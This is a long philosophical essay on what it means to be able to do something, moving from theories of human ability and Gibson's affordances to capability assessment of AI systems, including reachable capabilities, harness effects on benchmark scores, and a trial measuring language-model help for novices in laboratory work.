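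The analysis does not explain why some actions are available to an agent and others are not. Taking a red sweet is available to most people but not to Lehrer's man, and the obvious explanation is that he is unable to bring himself to choose one. But that explanation uses the notion of ability, which the analysis was supposed to explain. Mandelkern and colleagues acknowledge the threat of circularity but reply that they want to elucidate what "can" means, not reduce ability to something else. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that their version does not escape Lehrer's objection.

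For general abilities, the analysis adds a word like "generally". S has a general ability to A if, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, there is an available action such that S would A if S tried it. The proportion can be modest, so Stephen Curry can make a difficult three-point shot in this sense even if he misses about half of such shots. The position of the hidden "generally" also explains why "John can speak Greek" has two meanings. It can mean that in most normal situations there is something John can do to speak Greek, which is true only if he already knows the language, or that there is something he can do now, such as enrolling in a course, that would make him a normal Greek speaker.

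A lift can carry three thousand pounds, though lifts don't try to do anything. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that whoever loads the lift and presses the button does the trying. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, instead propose that an AI model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", so they have to define what trying means for a model.

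### Ability as possibility

Logicians and linguists have mostly started from a different thought, which is that being able to do something is a matter of its being possible to do it. They speak of *possible worlds*, meaning complete ways that things could be. On the *possibility analysis*,

S has the ability to A if and only if S does A in at least one possible world that meets condition C.

Condition C has to be specified, because almost anything is possible if we place no limits on how different the world may be. One proposal is that C admits only worlds with the same past and laws of nature as ours. Another, from David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer, is that the conversation determines C. Jane can ride her bicycle if the speakers hold fixed only her strength and training, but not if they also hold fixed that somebody has stolen it. The conditional analysis is roughly a special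 case, in which C admits only the world where S tries to A and everything else stays as close as possible to the way things are.

The analysis is too weak because a single world is enough to satisfy it. Nothing about Susie's arm or the local air rules out a lucky bullseye, so the analysis implies that she can hit one on her next throw. Restricting C to *normal* worlds doesn't help much. Mandelkern and colleagues point out that it would be at least as abnormal for a small child to say "The world is everything that is the case" as to hit a bullseye, yet Susie can certainly say that. *Ability and Possibility* traces many of the analysis's problems to its treatment of even an accidental performance as proof of an ability.

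In 1975 Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life and couldn't do it again. Hitting it was possible, since he did it, but he lacked the ability. Kenny concludes that ability doesn't follow the logical rule that whatever happens is possible. A supporter of the possibility analysis can drop that rule, since there are respectable logics of possibility without it.

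Kenny's claim that the player lacked the ability is also less clear than he supposed. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, imagines himself as the terrible player who hits the bullseye by a fluke, and argues that because he hit it on that throw, he was able to hit it on that throw. The argument is hard to deny, though part of its force may come from the words "was able to". In *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, Boylan and Schultheis note that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" has a prominent reading that entails that he did lift it. On that reading, the sentence means that Luc succeeded last night, and we can't infer from it what he could do tonight. Kenny and Boylan can both be right if Kenny means an ability that the player could use again and Boylan means what the player was able to do on one particular throw.

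Kenny's other objection is more damaging. Given a pack of cards, he has the ability to pick, on request, a card that is either red or black. But suppose the cards are face down. He then has neither the ability to pick a red card on request nor the ability to pick a black one. The possibility analysis can't accommodate this:

1. S can pick a card that is red or black. By the analysis, there is a world w that meets condition C, and in w S picks a card that is red or black.
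2. The card that S picks in w has a particular colour. So either S picks a red card in w or S picks a black card in w.
3. If S picks a red card in w, then there is a world meeting C in which S picks a red card. By the analysis, S can pick a red card.
4. If S picks a black card in w, then by the same reasoning S can pick a black card.
5. So S can pick a red card or S can pick a black card, which contradicts the description of the case.

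The only substantive premise is the analysis itself, and it makes no difference how we fill in condition C. Moving to a weaker logic does not help either, because even the weakest standard logic of possibility contains the rule that if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible.

Mark Brown replied in 1988 that S can A if S does A in every world of some suitable *set* of worlds. We can think of such a set as all the ways things might turn out once S takes a certain option, such as drawing the top card. The top card is red in some of these worlds and black in others. S picks a red or black card in all of them, so she has that ability, but she doesn't pick a red card in all of them or a black card in all of them. The argument fails at step 2, because the card has a definite colour in each world but its colour varies across the set.

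Brown's proposal requires an option that guarantees the result, which fits the idea that an ability gives the agent some control. It is weaker on claims that someone is *unable to avoid* something. On this proposal, "She cannot but draw a red card" should mean that she has no option that guarantees a card that isn't red. With the cards face down she has no such option, so the sentence is true even though she may well draw a black card. Mandelkern and colleagues find consequences of this kind implausible, though they note that Brown accepted them. On their own analysis, someone cannot but do a thing only if she would do it whichever available action she tried.

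Their analysis still has to deal with Kenny's card example, because it considers only one closest world for each action, and in that world she draws either a red card or a black one. They accept the conclusion for a single draw. They suggest that either "she can draw a red card now" or "she can draw a black card now" is true, although there may be no fact about which. They don't need to accept it for general abilities, because someone can draw a red-or-black card in enough normal situations without drawing red in enough of them or black in enough of them. This reply about general abilities is convincing, but it is harder to believe that, on a single draw from a face-down pack, a person either has the ability to draw red at will or has the ability to draw black at will.

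### Succeeding often enough

Jaster keeps the conditional analysis's link between wanting to do something and doing it, and the possibility analysis's idea that the relevant situations vary with the conversation. She also takes the idea of a proportion from Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions. In its simple form, her *success view* is:

An agent has the ability to perform an action if and only if it performs that action in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to.

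To avoid a regress, Jaster writes "intends" rather than "tries". If trying is an action, we can ask what it takes to be able to try. The answer would have to be that one tries often enough when one tries to try, and so on without end. The question doesn't arise for an intention, because an intention isn't an action. A mere desire couldn't replace the intention. Jaster can want to go dancing but want even more to go to bed, and staying at home on those evenings doesn't count against her ability to dance.

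The proportion of successes in possible situations, which she calls the *modal success rate*, differs from the agent's track record, which covers only the times when the agent actually intended to perform the action. The track record is evidence about the modal success rate but can mislead, as it would for a pianist who had only ever practised on a broken piano.

The success view handles Kenny's cards well. Someone who intends to pick a red or black card from an ordinary face-down pack succeeds every time. Someone who intends to pick a red card succeeds in about half the possible draws, because half the pack is red, and the same goes for black. If an ability requires a success rate well above half, she has the ability to pick a red-or-black card, but not the ability to pick a red one or the ability to pick a black one. The hopeless darts player also lacks the ability to hit the bullseye,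 since one bullseye in a lifetime of throws is far below any sensible standard.

Abilities come in degrees, and how often a person succeeds is only part of what makes one person more able than another. It also matters how good the performance is. Jaster therefore combines reliability R, the proportion of relevant situations in which the agent performs at all, with achievement A, the average quality of the performance. A situation in which the agent doesn't manage to perform counts as zero towards the average. The overall success rate is

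SR = (m × R) + (n × A),

where m and n are weights that depend on what matters in the context.

Suppose two pianists each intend to play a certain piece in ten relevant situations. Ana gets through it nine times, rather woodenly, and each performance scores 0.4 out of 1. Ben gets through it six times, beautifully, and each performance scores 0.9. Then R is 0.9 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben, while A is 0.36 for Ana (nine performances at 0.4, divided by ten) and 0.54 for Ben.

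| What matters | m | n | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reliability | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Mostly achievement | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Only achievement | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

If a speaker requires a success rate of at least 0.5, both pianists can play the piece when reliability and achievement matter equally, but only Ben can when achievement matters most, even though neither pianist has changed. Jaster presents the formula as a toy model and doesn't claim that people make such calculations. She also allows that the best or worst performance sometimes matters more than the average, as it might for an emergency doctor.

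Jaster also has to explain why a patient in a coma can't raise her arm, since if she ever intended to raise it, she would be awake and would probably succeed. Jaster answers that when we say she can't, we hold the coma fixed, so the relevant situations include none in which she intends to raise her arm. The proportion of successes is then either undefined or zero, so it isn't high enough for her to have the ability.

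That answer works for Lehrer's man too, provided we hold his aversion fixed and it prevents him from forming the intention. If we let the aversion vary because we want to know what he could do after therapy, he probably counts as able. So the verdict depends heavily on which facts we hold fixed. This isn't necessarily a fault, since ordinary speakers also disagree about such cases until somebody says what they have in mind.

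To account for David's breathing, the full version of the success view lets the agent intend something other than A, as long as doing A would count as a success in response to that intention. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, raises a further difficulty for proportions by disputing the natural idea that an ability is more fallible the larger the share of attempts that fail.

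### Are abilities dispositions?

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara have defended *new dispositionalism*, the view that an ability is a disposition. On Fara's 2008 version, S has the ability to A in circumstances C if and only if S has the disposition to A when, in circumstances C, S tries to A. A tennis player who is able to serve is disposed to serve when she tries to, just as a glass is disposed to break when struck.

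The view is attractive because the counterexamples to the conditional analysis of abilities resemble familiar counterexamples about dispositions. Vetter explains the parallel in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*. The gust of wind that spoils a good golfer's shot is a mask, like the packing that keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Lehrer's man would gain the ability if he made the choice, just as a finkish dead wire would become live if a conductor touched it. A theory of dispositions that can handle the glass and the wire should also handle the golfer and Lehrer's man. Vihvelin accordingly adopts Lewis's analysis, on which the agent must keep some internal property B that, together with her choice, would cause the action.

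It is uncertain how well this works for Lehrer's man. His hand and arm work perfectly and would bring the sweet to his mouth if he chose to take one, so he may well already have a suitable property B. Fara argues that his own version handles such cases correctly, but Randolph Clarke has doubts.

Clarke's main objection, from 2009, is about control. Suppose something would stop a person from doing A if she tried, and neither the obstacle nor its effect is up to her. She may still have the disposition, just as the packed glass is still fragile. But Clarke argues that it is then not up to her whether she exercises it, and that in an ordinary sense she is unable to do A. In a fitting example from Mandelkern and colleagues, someone who would break a vase by dropping it has wrapped it in bubble wrap that she can't currently remove, so she can't break it right now.

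The new dispositionalist can fairly reply that she lacks only the specific ability and that the theory is about general ability. Mandelkern and colleagues treat the vase in the same way. But then we can't work out from the theory alone what an agent is in a position to do on a given occasion, which is often what people want to know when they ask what somebody can do.

Vetter disputes the other half of the theory, the claim that trying triggers an ability. A glass that shatters at a soprano's high note doesn't manifest a disposition to break when *struck*. Likewise, an action that doesn't come from an attempt can't manifest a disposition to act when one *tries*. But people exercise abilities without trying all the time. Vetter scratched her nose without deciding to while thinking about a sentence of her paper, and the coordinated movement of her arm and fingers clearly exercised her motor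 abilities. A cyclist who nearly loses her balance on a wet road stays upright through a series of small movements she has no time to choose.

A new dispositionalist could accept all this and still hold that everyone who *has* an ability would use it if she tried. Vetter therefore adds cases in which trying spoils the performance. Some people move or sing with effortless grace but become stilted as soon as they try to be graceful. A brilliant poet may sit at her desk for days and write nothing, then think of a poem while doing the dishes. It would be absurd to say that she lacks the ability to write poems.

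Vetter considers several ways to save the theory. Some philosophers hold that every action includes an attempt, so that even the nose-scratcher tried. But this doesn't help with the poet, who tries and produces nothing. Fara suggests that people can try indirectly, by putting themselves in circumstances that favour the result. For example, he can fall asleep by closing his eyes and doing long division in his head. In the same way, perhaps the poet can try to write by doing the dishes.

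Vetter objects that Fara's broad notion makes trying far too easy. She can't jump three metres high, but she could get on a trampoline, which would make such a jump more likely. Someone who can't swim can take lessons. On Fara's notion, both would already have abilities that they could at best acquire. And the notion is still too narrow for the poet, because many direct ways of trying would fail, just as the concrete block with one weak corner survives most blows.

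Another repair borrows from theories of action the idea that a person can do A intentionally while intending something larger. A commuter, for example, takes each step because she intends to walk to work. Vetter replies that countless slightly different steps would get her there. She can take any one of them, but her intention to walk to work doesn't dispose her to take that one in particular.

Those who think abilities are dispositions might leave trying out of their account. Ryle suggested in 1949 that people who know how to do something tend to do it *well* when they do it, and Ernest Sosa and John Greco have described abilities as dispositions to succeed. On this view, the poet is able because her poems are excellent when she writes them, even if she rarely manages to write one. Vetter thinks this approach avoids the earlier problems but faces serious counterexamples of its own. One worry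 is that some activities, such as talking to oneself, have no obvious standard of success. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) examine both approaches and conclude that no such account can succeed because abilities and dispositions differ in principle.

For Helen Steward, the difference is that an agent can refrain. A fragile glass has a *one-way power*, because it breaks whenever the conditions for its breaking are met. An agent has *two-way powers*, which she can exercise or not at a given moment, even if everything before that moment stays the same. The player at the service line can serve or hold on to the ball.

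A new dispositionalist can describe the same player as having two dispositions, to serve if she tries to serve and to hold back if she tries to hold back. This captures much of what people mean by having a choice. But Steward wants a power that leaves both outcomes open given the same past, and the two dispositions don't provide it because each outcome follows from a different attempt. Whether anyone has such a power is a central question in the debate about free will.

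Mayr and Vetter, in *Adaptive abilities*, agree that abilities seem to put the agent in control, but they look for the difference in how she exercises them. They argue that most theories deal only with whether the agent would succeed in certain possible situations, and neglect what they call adaptivity. Vetter's example is a cyclist who slows down when she sees a car coming and shifts her weight when the road is wet. Her ability to cycle shows itself in these adjustments as well as in her getting to work.

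## Affordances: what surroundings and tools make possible

When Jane's bicycle was stolen, she could no longer ride it, though nothing about Jane herself had changed. Theories of ability concentrate on what the rider brings, such as her strength, her balance and her intention to ride. J. J. Gibson instead asked what things like the bicycle and the road offer to someone who can ride. English had no noun for this, so he coined "affordance" from the verb "afford". *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision, defines an affordance as what the environment provides to an animal, whether it helps or harms.

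His basic example is the ground. A surface can support an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure all four properties without mentioning animals, but how large and rigid the surface must be depends on the animal. A pond supports a water bug but not a horse. A surface that is also knee-high can serve as a seat, but a child's knee height is too low for an adult. Hand size similarly limits what a person can grasp. A person can grasp a five-inch cube, but a ten-inch one needs a handle.

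Gibson wrote that an affordance is neither an objective property nor a subjective one, "or it is both if you like", which has confused a lot of readers. Vetter thinks affordances are only subjective in the sense that they are relative to an animal, and that seems right. Whether a step is higher than a person's knee depends on that person's body, but not on their opinion.

Affordances can also be harmful. A cliff edge affords falling off, and a knife affords cutting or being cut, depending on how a person holds it. One object can have many affordances. The same stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer. People also change what their surroundings afford, for example by cutting stairs into slopes that were too steep to walk up. This raises the question of how high a step can be before a person can no longer step up onto it.

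### Measuring a staircase

In 1984, William Warren showed pictures of staircases to two groups of men, one short and one tall, and asked whether they could climb each staircase normally, without using their hands or knees. The staircases differed in the height of the riser, the vertical part of each step. The tall men accepted higher risers, but both groups switched from "climbable" to "unclimbable" when the riser height was about 0.88 times their leg length.

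The 88% figure also appears in OUHSC's *Climbability*, a short note from the University of Oklahoma's health sciences centre, which explains that Warren calculated leg length by subtracting sitting height from standing height. The note says the judgement was about sitting on a surface, but Warren's experiments were about climbing. At a ratio of 88%, someone with 75-centimetre legs should judge risers above about 66 centimetres too high to climb, and for someone with 90-centimetre legs the limit should be about 79 centimetres.

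Warren could also predict the ratio from the geometry of the leg. Suppose you stand on one straight leg of length L, which puts your hip at height L. Now lift the other knee as far as it will go, so that the thigh points upwards and the lower leg folds back down beside it. If the thigh has length T and the lower leg, including the foot, has length S, the raised foot reaches a height of

R = L + T − S.

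The lower leg is longer than the thigh by roughly 12% of total leg length, so R is about 0.88L. In further experiments, Warren measured how much energy people used to climb stairs with risers of different heights. They used the least energy when the riser was about a quarter of their leg length, and people judging by eye also preferred risers of about that height.

This is a good example of what Gibson meant. The ratio of riser height to leg length comes close to settling whether stairs are climbable, though neither measurement does so alone. However, the 0.88 came from people's judgements about pictures, so it is evidence about the limit of climbing only because the leg model gives the same answer. The limit also depends on more than leg length. When researchers repeated the work with older adults, leg length alone no longer predicted the highest step they could manage, and the model needed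 extra terms for factors such as lost strength.

A single cut-off also makes the boundary look sharper than it is. Some affordance researchers set it at the best a person ever manages, while others set it at the point where the person succeeds in 50%, 67% or 75% of trials. In *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, Franchak and Adolph (2014) propose replacing the cut-off with a curve that gives the probability of success at every size of step, slope or gap.

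They illustrate this with two people who walked repeatedly through openings of different widths, without turning their shoulders. A narrow-shouldered woman succeeded half the time at 46.6 centimetres and a broad-shouldered man at 55.2. The curves also had different spreads, 0.7 centimetres for her and 1.4 for him, which means that her results varied less from trial to trial. If we treat those spreads as standard deviations of a normal curve, we can work out how often each of them should get through a given opening:

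| Width of opening | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| 46 cm | 20% | 0% |
| 48 cm | 98% | 0% |
| 54 cm | 100% | 20% |
| 56 cm | 100% | 72% |
| 58 cm | 100% | 98% |

The man gets through a 54-centimetre opening about one time in five. That might be enough to say the opening affords him passage if he is escaping from a fire, but not if he is carrying a tray of glasses.

Measuring such a curve takes care. If the true success rate at some width is 20% and the tester allows only two attempts, the measured rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, all of which are wrong. If success goes from rare to reliable within two centimetres, a tester who changes the width in steps of five centimetres will miss the transition. Franchak and Adolph therefore recommend procedures that find a person's threshold quickly and then concentrate the trials around it.

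They also found that body measurements can be a poor guide to what a body can do. They followed a woman through pregnancy, and at every session she squeezed sideways through openings narrower than her torso, because her torso could compress. Among 178 infants walking down slopes, age explained 41% of the variation in how steep a slope they could manage, and walking experience explained 60%.

### Unused and unnoticed

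A staircase that nobody climbs is still climbable. Climbing usually starts when somebody decides to climb, so the trigger for most affordances of this kind lies in the animal. But some affordances don't require a decision, as when someone falls off a cliff after a careless step.

Gibson insisted that an affordance stays the same whether or not anyone wants to use it. The psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox "invites" letters only when the person looking at it has a letter to send. Gibson replied that the postbox affords posting letters all the time, to any letter-writer in a community with a postal system. Having a letter to send only makes you pay attention to the postbox. Abolishing the postal service would remove the affordance, even if the box and the letter-writer stayed the same.

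An affordance can also exist without being noticed, and people can see one that isn't there. In an experiment by Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk, a sheet of glass extended over a drop. Many crawling infants patted the glass but would not venture onto it, although it would have held them. An adult who walks into a closed glass door makes the opposite mistake, seeing a way through where there is none. In both cases the light reaching the eye is the same as if there were only air ahead, but whether the glass can support or block someone doesn't depend on what they see.

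A person may leave an affordance unused because they don't want to use it or don't know it is there. Someone who watches only the behaviour can't tell which reason applies, or whether the affordance exists at all. For this reason, Franchak and Adolph first measure how often a person can get through an opening, and then separately measure how well the person's judgements match that ability.

### Does the affordance belong to the stairs?

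If climbability depends on both the stairs and the legs, it isn't obvious which of them has it. The dispute over this is largely about dispositions, and some of the arguments are the same as those about glasses and golfers.

Michael Turvey proposed in 1992 that affordances are dispositions of things in the environment. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, and water is disposed to dissolve salt. Turvey thought that stairs similarly have a disposition to be climbed, which complements an animal's disposition to climb them. He called the animal's disposition an *effectivity*. This view is attractive because it places affordances in the environment, as Gibson seemed to, and explains how stairs can afford climbing when nobody is on them.

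But Turvey also held that a disposition always shows itself in suitable circumstances, as salt dissolves when put in water. If climbability were like that, a person with the right legs who came to the right stairs would have to climb them. Stoffregen (2003), in *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System*, rejected the dispositional definition partly for this reason. In a line Vetter quotes, he wrote, "Affordances are what one can do, not what one must do."

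Andrea Scarantino's version, also from 2003, is harder to knock down because it specifies the trigger. Roughly, it goes:

An object X affords M to an organism O at a time if and only if, in normal background conditions, M would happen with a certain probability if the triggering circumstances occurred.

Here M is an event that involves both X and O, such as O's climbing X. The triggering circumstances can include O's choosing to climb, so stairs can afford climbing without making anyone climb them. The probability allows for failed attempts, and we could read it off one of Franchak and Adolph's curves.

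Vetter thinks this condition is still too strong. A rattle of the right size affords grasping to a baby even though most of the baby's attempts will fail, so it is false that the baby would succeed if it tried. We can't fix this by saying that a *normal* child would succeed, because the question was what the rattle affords this baby. In her view, an affordance implies only that the action is possible, perhaps to some minimum degree.

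Scarantino can reply that the probability in his formula can be low. He was inclined to reserve "affords" for reliable cases, but his formula doesn't require this. If he allows low probabilities, he and Vetter don't disagree about the baby's chances, only about how probable success must be before "affords" applies. I doubt that there is one answer, because the threshold depends on the situation, just as the 54-centimetre opening is passable for someone escaping a fire but not for someone carrying a tray.

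Ferretti and Zipoli Caiani (2024), in *An all-purpose framework for affordances*, propose keeping Turvey's account alongside Scarantino's. A healthy person who sees a cup could pick it up but often doesn't, which fits Scarantino's account. But some patients with brain damage can't stop themselves from handling objects within reach, and for them encountering the object seems to be enough to trigger the action. The motor areas of a healthy brain also respond automatically to a graspable object, even when no movement follows. These cases support Turvey's account as a description of some responses to affordances, but it still doesn't fit the ordinary staircase, which most people walk past without climbing.

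Anthony Chemero argued in 2003 that affordances are instead relations between an animal's abilities and features of its environment. On this view, climbability belongs to the stairs and the climber together, much as being taller is a relation between two people. Vetter reports two arguments for relational views. Chemero argues that if you and I each directly perceive what the stairs afford us, we must perceive different things, since we have different legs. Stoffregen argues that if I perceive only that the stairs are climbable for animals with legs of a certain length, I can't use that information unless I also know how long my own legs are. If I perceive a relation that already includes me, I can act on it at once.

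The main objection to defining affordances as relations to an animal's abilities comes from evolution. Edward Reed regarded affordances as resources that shape natural selection, so some must exist before any animal can exploit them. For example, a berry might contain nutrients that no existing animal can digest, and over many generations some species might evolve to digest them. On the relational view, the berry affords nothing until then, which makes it hard to say what the species was adapting to.

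Vetter suggests that the distinctions she drew for the key and the door can accommodate all of these accounts. The berry has an intrinsic potentiality to feed animals with a certain kind of gut, whether or not such animals exist. If one does, it and the berry have a joint potentiality, which is Chemero's relation. Because of this joint potentiality, the berry also has an extrinsic potentiality to feed this particular animal (her reading of Scarantino) or to feed some animal or other (her reading of Turvey). She thinks the question of which of these potentialities to call an "affordance" is merely verbal.

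She still has to show that affordances are potentialities and don't simply consist in ordinary physical properties such as height and diameter. She argues from perception. We can see both that a step is climbable and how high it is, so the two are easy to confuse. But we can perceive that milk is nourishing without perceiving the lactose that helps to make it so. So in such cases we must be perceiving something other than the causal basis.

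Colin McGinn objects that eyes can't respond to what *would* happen. Vetter answers that the potentiality is a property the milk actually has now, and that we often perceive more than what stimulates the retina. But her argument assumes that we perceive affordances directly rather than infer them from colour and shape. The psychologists' opponents deny this.

A more serious difficulty is that it takes very little for something to have a potentiality. If even a rock has some potentiality to break, a garden wall has some potentiality for a toddler to climb it. Vetter accepts that not every potentiality is an affordance and leaves the dividing line open. We can learn from her account what sort of thing an affordance is, but we still have to take measurements to find out whether this wall is safe to leave a toddler next to.

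We don't need to settle here whether an affordance belongs to the surroundings or to the agent, as long as we specify both. Whether stairs can be climbed depends on the climber as well as the stairs, so a claim that mentions only one of them is incomplete.

### Affordances for an AI system

People who assess AI systems have borrowed the word. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey and colleagues (2023) use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities in its environment that a system can use to influence the world, such as internet access or a tool that runs code. They distinguish three kinds of capability. *Absolute* capabilities are what a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. *Contextual* capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. *Reachable* capabilities are the contextual ones plus those it could gain by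 using its current affordances to get more.

A language model might write good programs and be able to send email, but have no way to run code. Running a program is an absolute capability of this model, because it could do so if somebody connected it to a computer, but it isn't a contextual capability. It is a reachable capability if someone the model can email would run an attached program on request or sell the model time on a server.

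To work out what a system could reach, we first list the affordances it has and the actions they allow. We then add any further affordances those actions would bring, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. The list can grow quickly, since a system that can obtain money can obtain most of what money buys.

The contextual kind is close to what philosophers call specific ability, and the absolute kind partly resembles general ability. The reachable kind has no standard counterpart. Giving it a separate name avoids the mistake of counting anyone who could take swimming lessons as already able to swim. An auditor can say that a system could gain the means to run code by sending one email, without claiming that it can already run code.

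This matches Gibson in one respect more closely than people's way of speaking suggests, because what a tool affords depends on the model using it. A search tool affords searching only to a model that can produce requests in the right format and make sense of the results. Auditors tend to list tools as if they were possessions, saying that one system has web search and another has a bank account. Such a list leaves out whether the model can use the tools.

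We also can't tell from the list which affordances a system will find. Suppose a tester leaves a password in a file and the model never opens the file. On Gibson's view the file still affords access, just as the glass over the drop would have held the infants. A different prompt might lead the model to look for the password, so it would be a mistake to remove it from the list just because the model missed it once.

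Gibson's affordances are good or bad for the animal, whereas an auditor mostly worries about harm to everybody else, but this difference matters little. The idea of an unlimited set of affordances is harder to accept, because for Gibson the animal's own capacities limit its affordances. A model connected to a strong chess program can beat a grandmaster just by copying moves from one window to another. In a generous enough environment, nearly any system has nearly any absolute capability, and we learn nothing about a system from the term. To be useful, the term needs a limit on how much of the work the surroundings may do, and setting that limit is partly a question of which bearer the claim is about.

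### One model, two harnesses

A recent result gives some idea of how much surroundings can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive environments, like video games without instructions, where the player must discover both the rules and the goal. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

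These scores came out on the same day and for the same model, so the 37-point gap reflects the change of harness rather than an improvement in the model. Similarly, putting a handle on the cube changes what a person can lift without changing the hand. Managing the context might matter in a game of this kind because a player has to remember rules discovered early on, and a language model may lose them once they drop out of the context window. We can't tell from the two scores alone which feature of the second harness made the difference.

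With suitable software around it, the model can work out the rules of more of these games than the first result alone would have led us to believe. That result came from a single harness, and a model's score can change with the harness, just as whether a person can walk through a doorway depends on its width.

Unlike the chess program, this harness probably leaves the main task to the model. It keeps track of what has happened so far, but the model still has to discover the rules of the game. The harness seems closer to the pencil that helps a reader through Chomsky's tangled sentence, since the reader still has to know English. The difference is a matter of degree, though, and a harness that contained hints about how such games usually work would be much harder to defend as only an aid.

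ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models from different companies, which makes sense because an adapter built for one company's model may not fit another's. But for estimating what a well-resourced developer could get out of GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% is the relevant figure, and 62.7% would be badly misleading.

### What a model affords a beginner

So far the AI system has been the agent and its tools have been the surroundings. When a person uses a chatbot, the person has the goal and does the work, and the model is part of what the environment offers. Many worries about misuse concern this second case, such as the fear that a model will let somebody with no training do dangerous things in a laboratory.

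Models do well on written tests of biological knowledge, but those tests don't measure what a person can do with a model's help. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet and mid-2025 language models or the internet alone. The participants then attempted real laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The primary endpoint, the main result chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed the core of the process.

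Access to the models made no significant difference. Four participants with models succeeded (about 5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). In Gibson's terms, the models gave these participants no measurable affordance for this laboratory work beyond what the internet already provided.

This result doesn't establish that the models can't help. With so few successes, a trial of this size would probably have missed even a true doubling of the completion rate. Results on individual tasks mildly suggest that the models helped. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing outside the body, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference was also not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with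 a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

The trial also can't distinguish a missing affordance from one that nobody noticed. A novice whose cells are dying may not realise that anything is wrong, or may not know which details to mention when asking for advice, and so never get the right answer even though the model could have given it. This may not matter for predicting what happens when beginners get access to such a model, because these failures are part of the outcome, but it matters a good deal for predicting what the same model would do for a user who knows what to ask.

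The result applies to novices working under the trial's conditions with mid-2025 models, which newer models have since surpassed. A stronger model might infer from a vague description that the cells are contaminated and request a photograph, which would change what the tool makes possible. Some practice at the bench would change what the novices could do with the model's help. A trial with experienced biologists, or with novices who had spent a month learning how to question a model, would measure different affordances even if it used the same models.

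## When a language model counts as able to do something

In the laboratory trial, the novices supplied the goal and made the attempts, and the language models only helped. But people also say that a model itself can do things, such as add two-digit numbers or write malware. On the usual theories, a person can do whatever she would do if she tried, and it isn't clear what would count as trying in a language model. In 2024, Harding and Sharadin proposed keeping the conditional form of these theories and replacing the attempt with something a tester can check.

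They leave aside what people can do *with* a model, as in that trial, because that needs a separate account.

Harding and Sharadin's running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To test him, someone has to choose some vases and decide what counts as success. Each vase is a *query*, and Kevin succeeds if his verdict matches what the testers already know. The lighting, the time he gets and whether he may pick up the vase are background conditions. In a test of whether a model can add, the queries are pairs of numbers, and the model succeeds when it outputs their sum. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and any tools. Harding and Sharadin also count the software that splits text into tokens as a background condition, so by "the model" they mean only the function that scores tokens.

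### Three requirements

Kevin might identify one forgery by luck, so an account of ability has to require *reliability*. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token in its vocabulary equally likely. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text that a language model can write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, its chance of producing one particular three-token answer is 1 in 125 trillion. If ability required only that success be possible, UNIFORM would be able to write all of that text, but Harding and Sharadin think that very few ability claims are true of it.

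How reliably a model must do something to count as able to do it depends on the purpose. With something like hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern. It also matters whether a model fails on the same tasks every time. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares invented results for two models that each attempt ten tasks four times. The first model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. The second solves nine tasks at least once, but none on all four attempts. If the second model succeeds 24 times in total, both have a pass rate of 60%. A user who needs the right answer on the first attempt would prefer the first model, but the second can solve three more tasks for a user willing to try again.

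An account of ability must also separate *competence from performance*, since Kevin keeps his ability to spot forgeries even when bad light stops him from spotting them. For language models, Harding and Sharadin cite Mirchandani and colleagues, who improved models' results on a set of abstract puzzles just by changing how the software split the puzzles into tokens.

These two requirements suggest what Harding and Sharadin call the *orthodox* analysis, which they believe most machine-learning researchers work with:

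A model is able to do X if and only if it reliably does X across the queries under at least one set of background conditions.

This excludes UNIFORM, and it doesn't count a badly worded prompt against a model. But it allows success by any means. A prompting strategy can be any rule that turns a query into an input, so a tester could turn 23 and 34 into "Output 57", and 41 and 12 into "Output 53". The tester would be doing all the adding, but the model would give the correct sum every time, so the orthodox analysis would count it as able to add.

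Harding and Sharadin therefore add a third requirement, *non-coincidence*. Kevin might be sorting the vases by their condition, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Or he might have memorised the answers, as models sometimes memorise test data. Such a shortcut makes his successes coincidental only if it would give the wrong verdict on some possible vase. If a rule of thumb gave the right verdict on every possible vase, they would accept that Kevin can detect forgeries by using it.

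### A substitute for trying

Their own analysis, the *conditional analysis of model abilities*, can be put like this:

A model is able to do X if and only if there are background conditions in which, reliably across the queries, it succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X.

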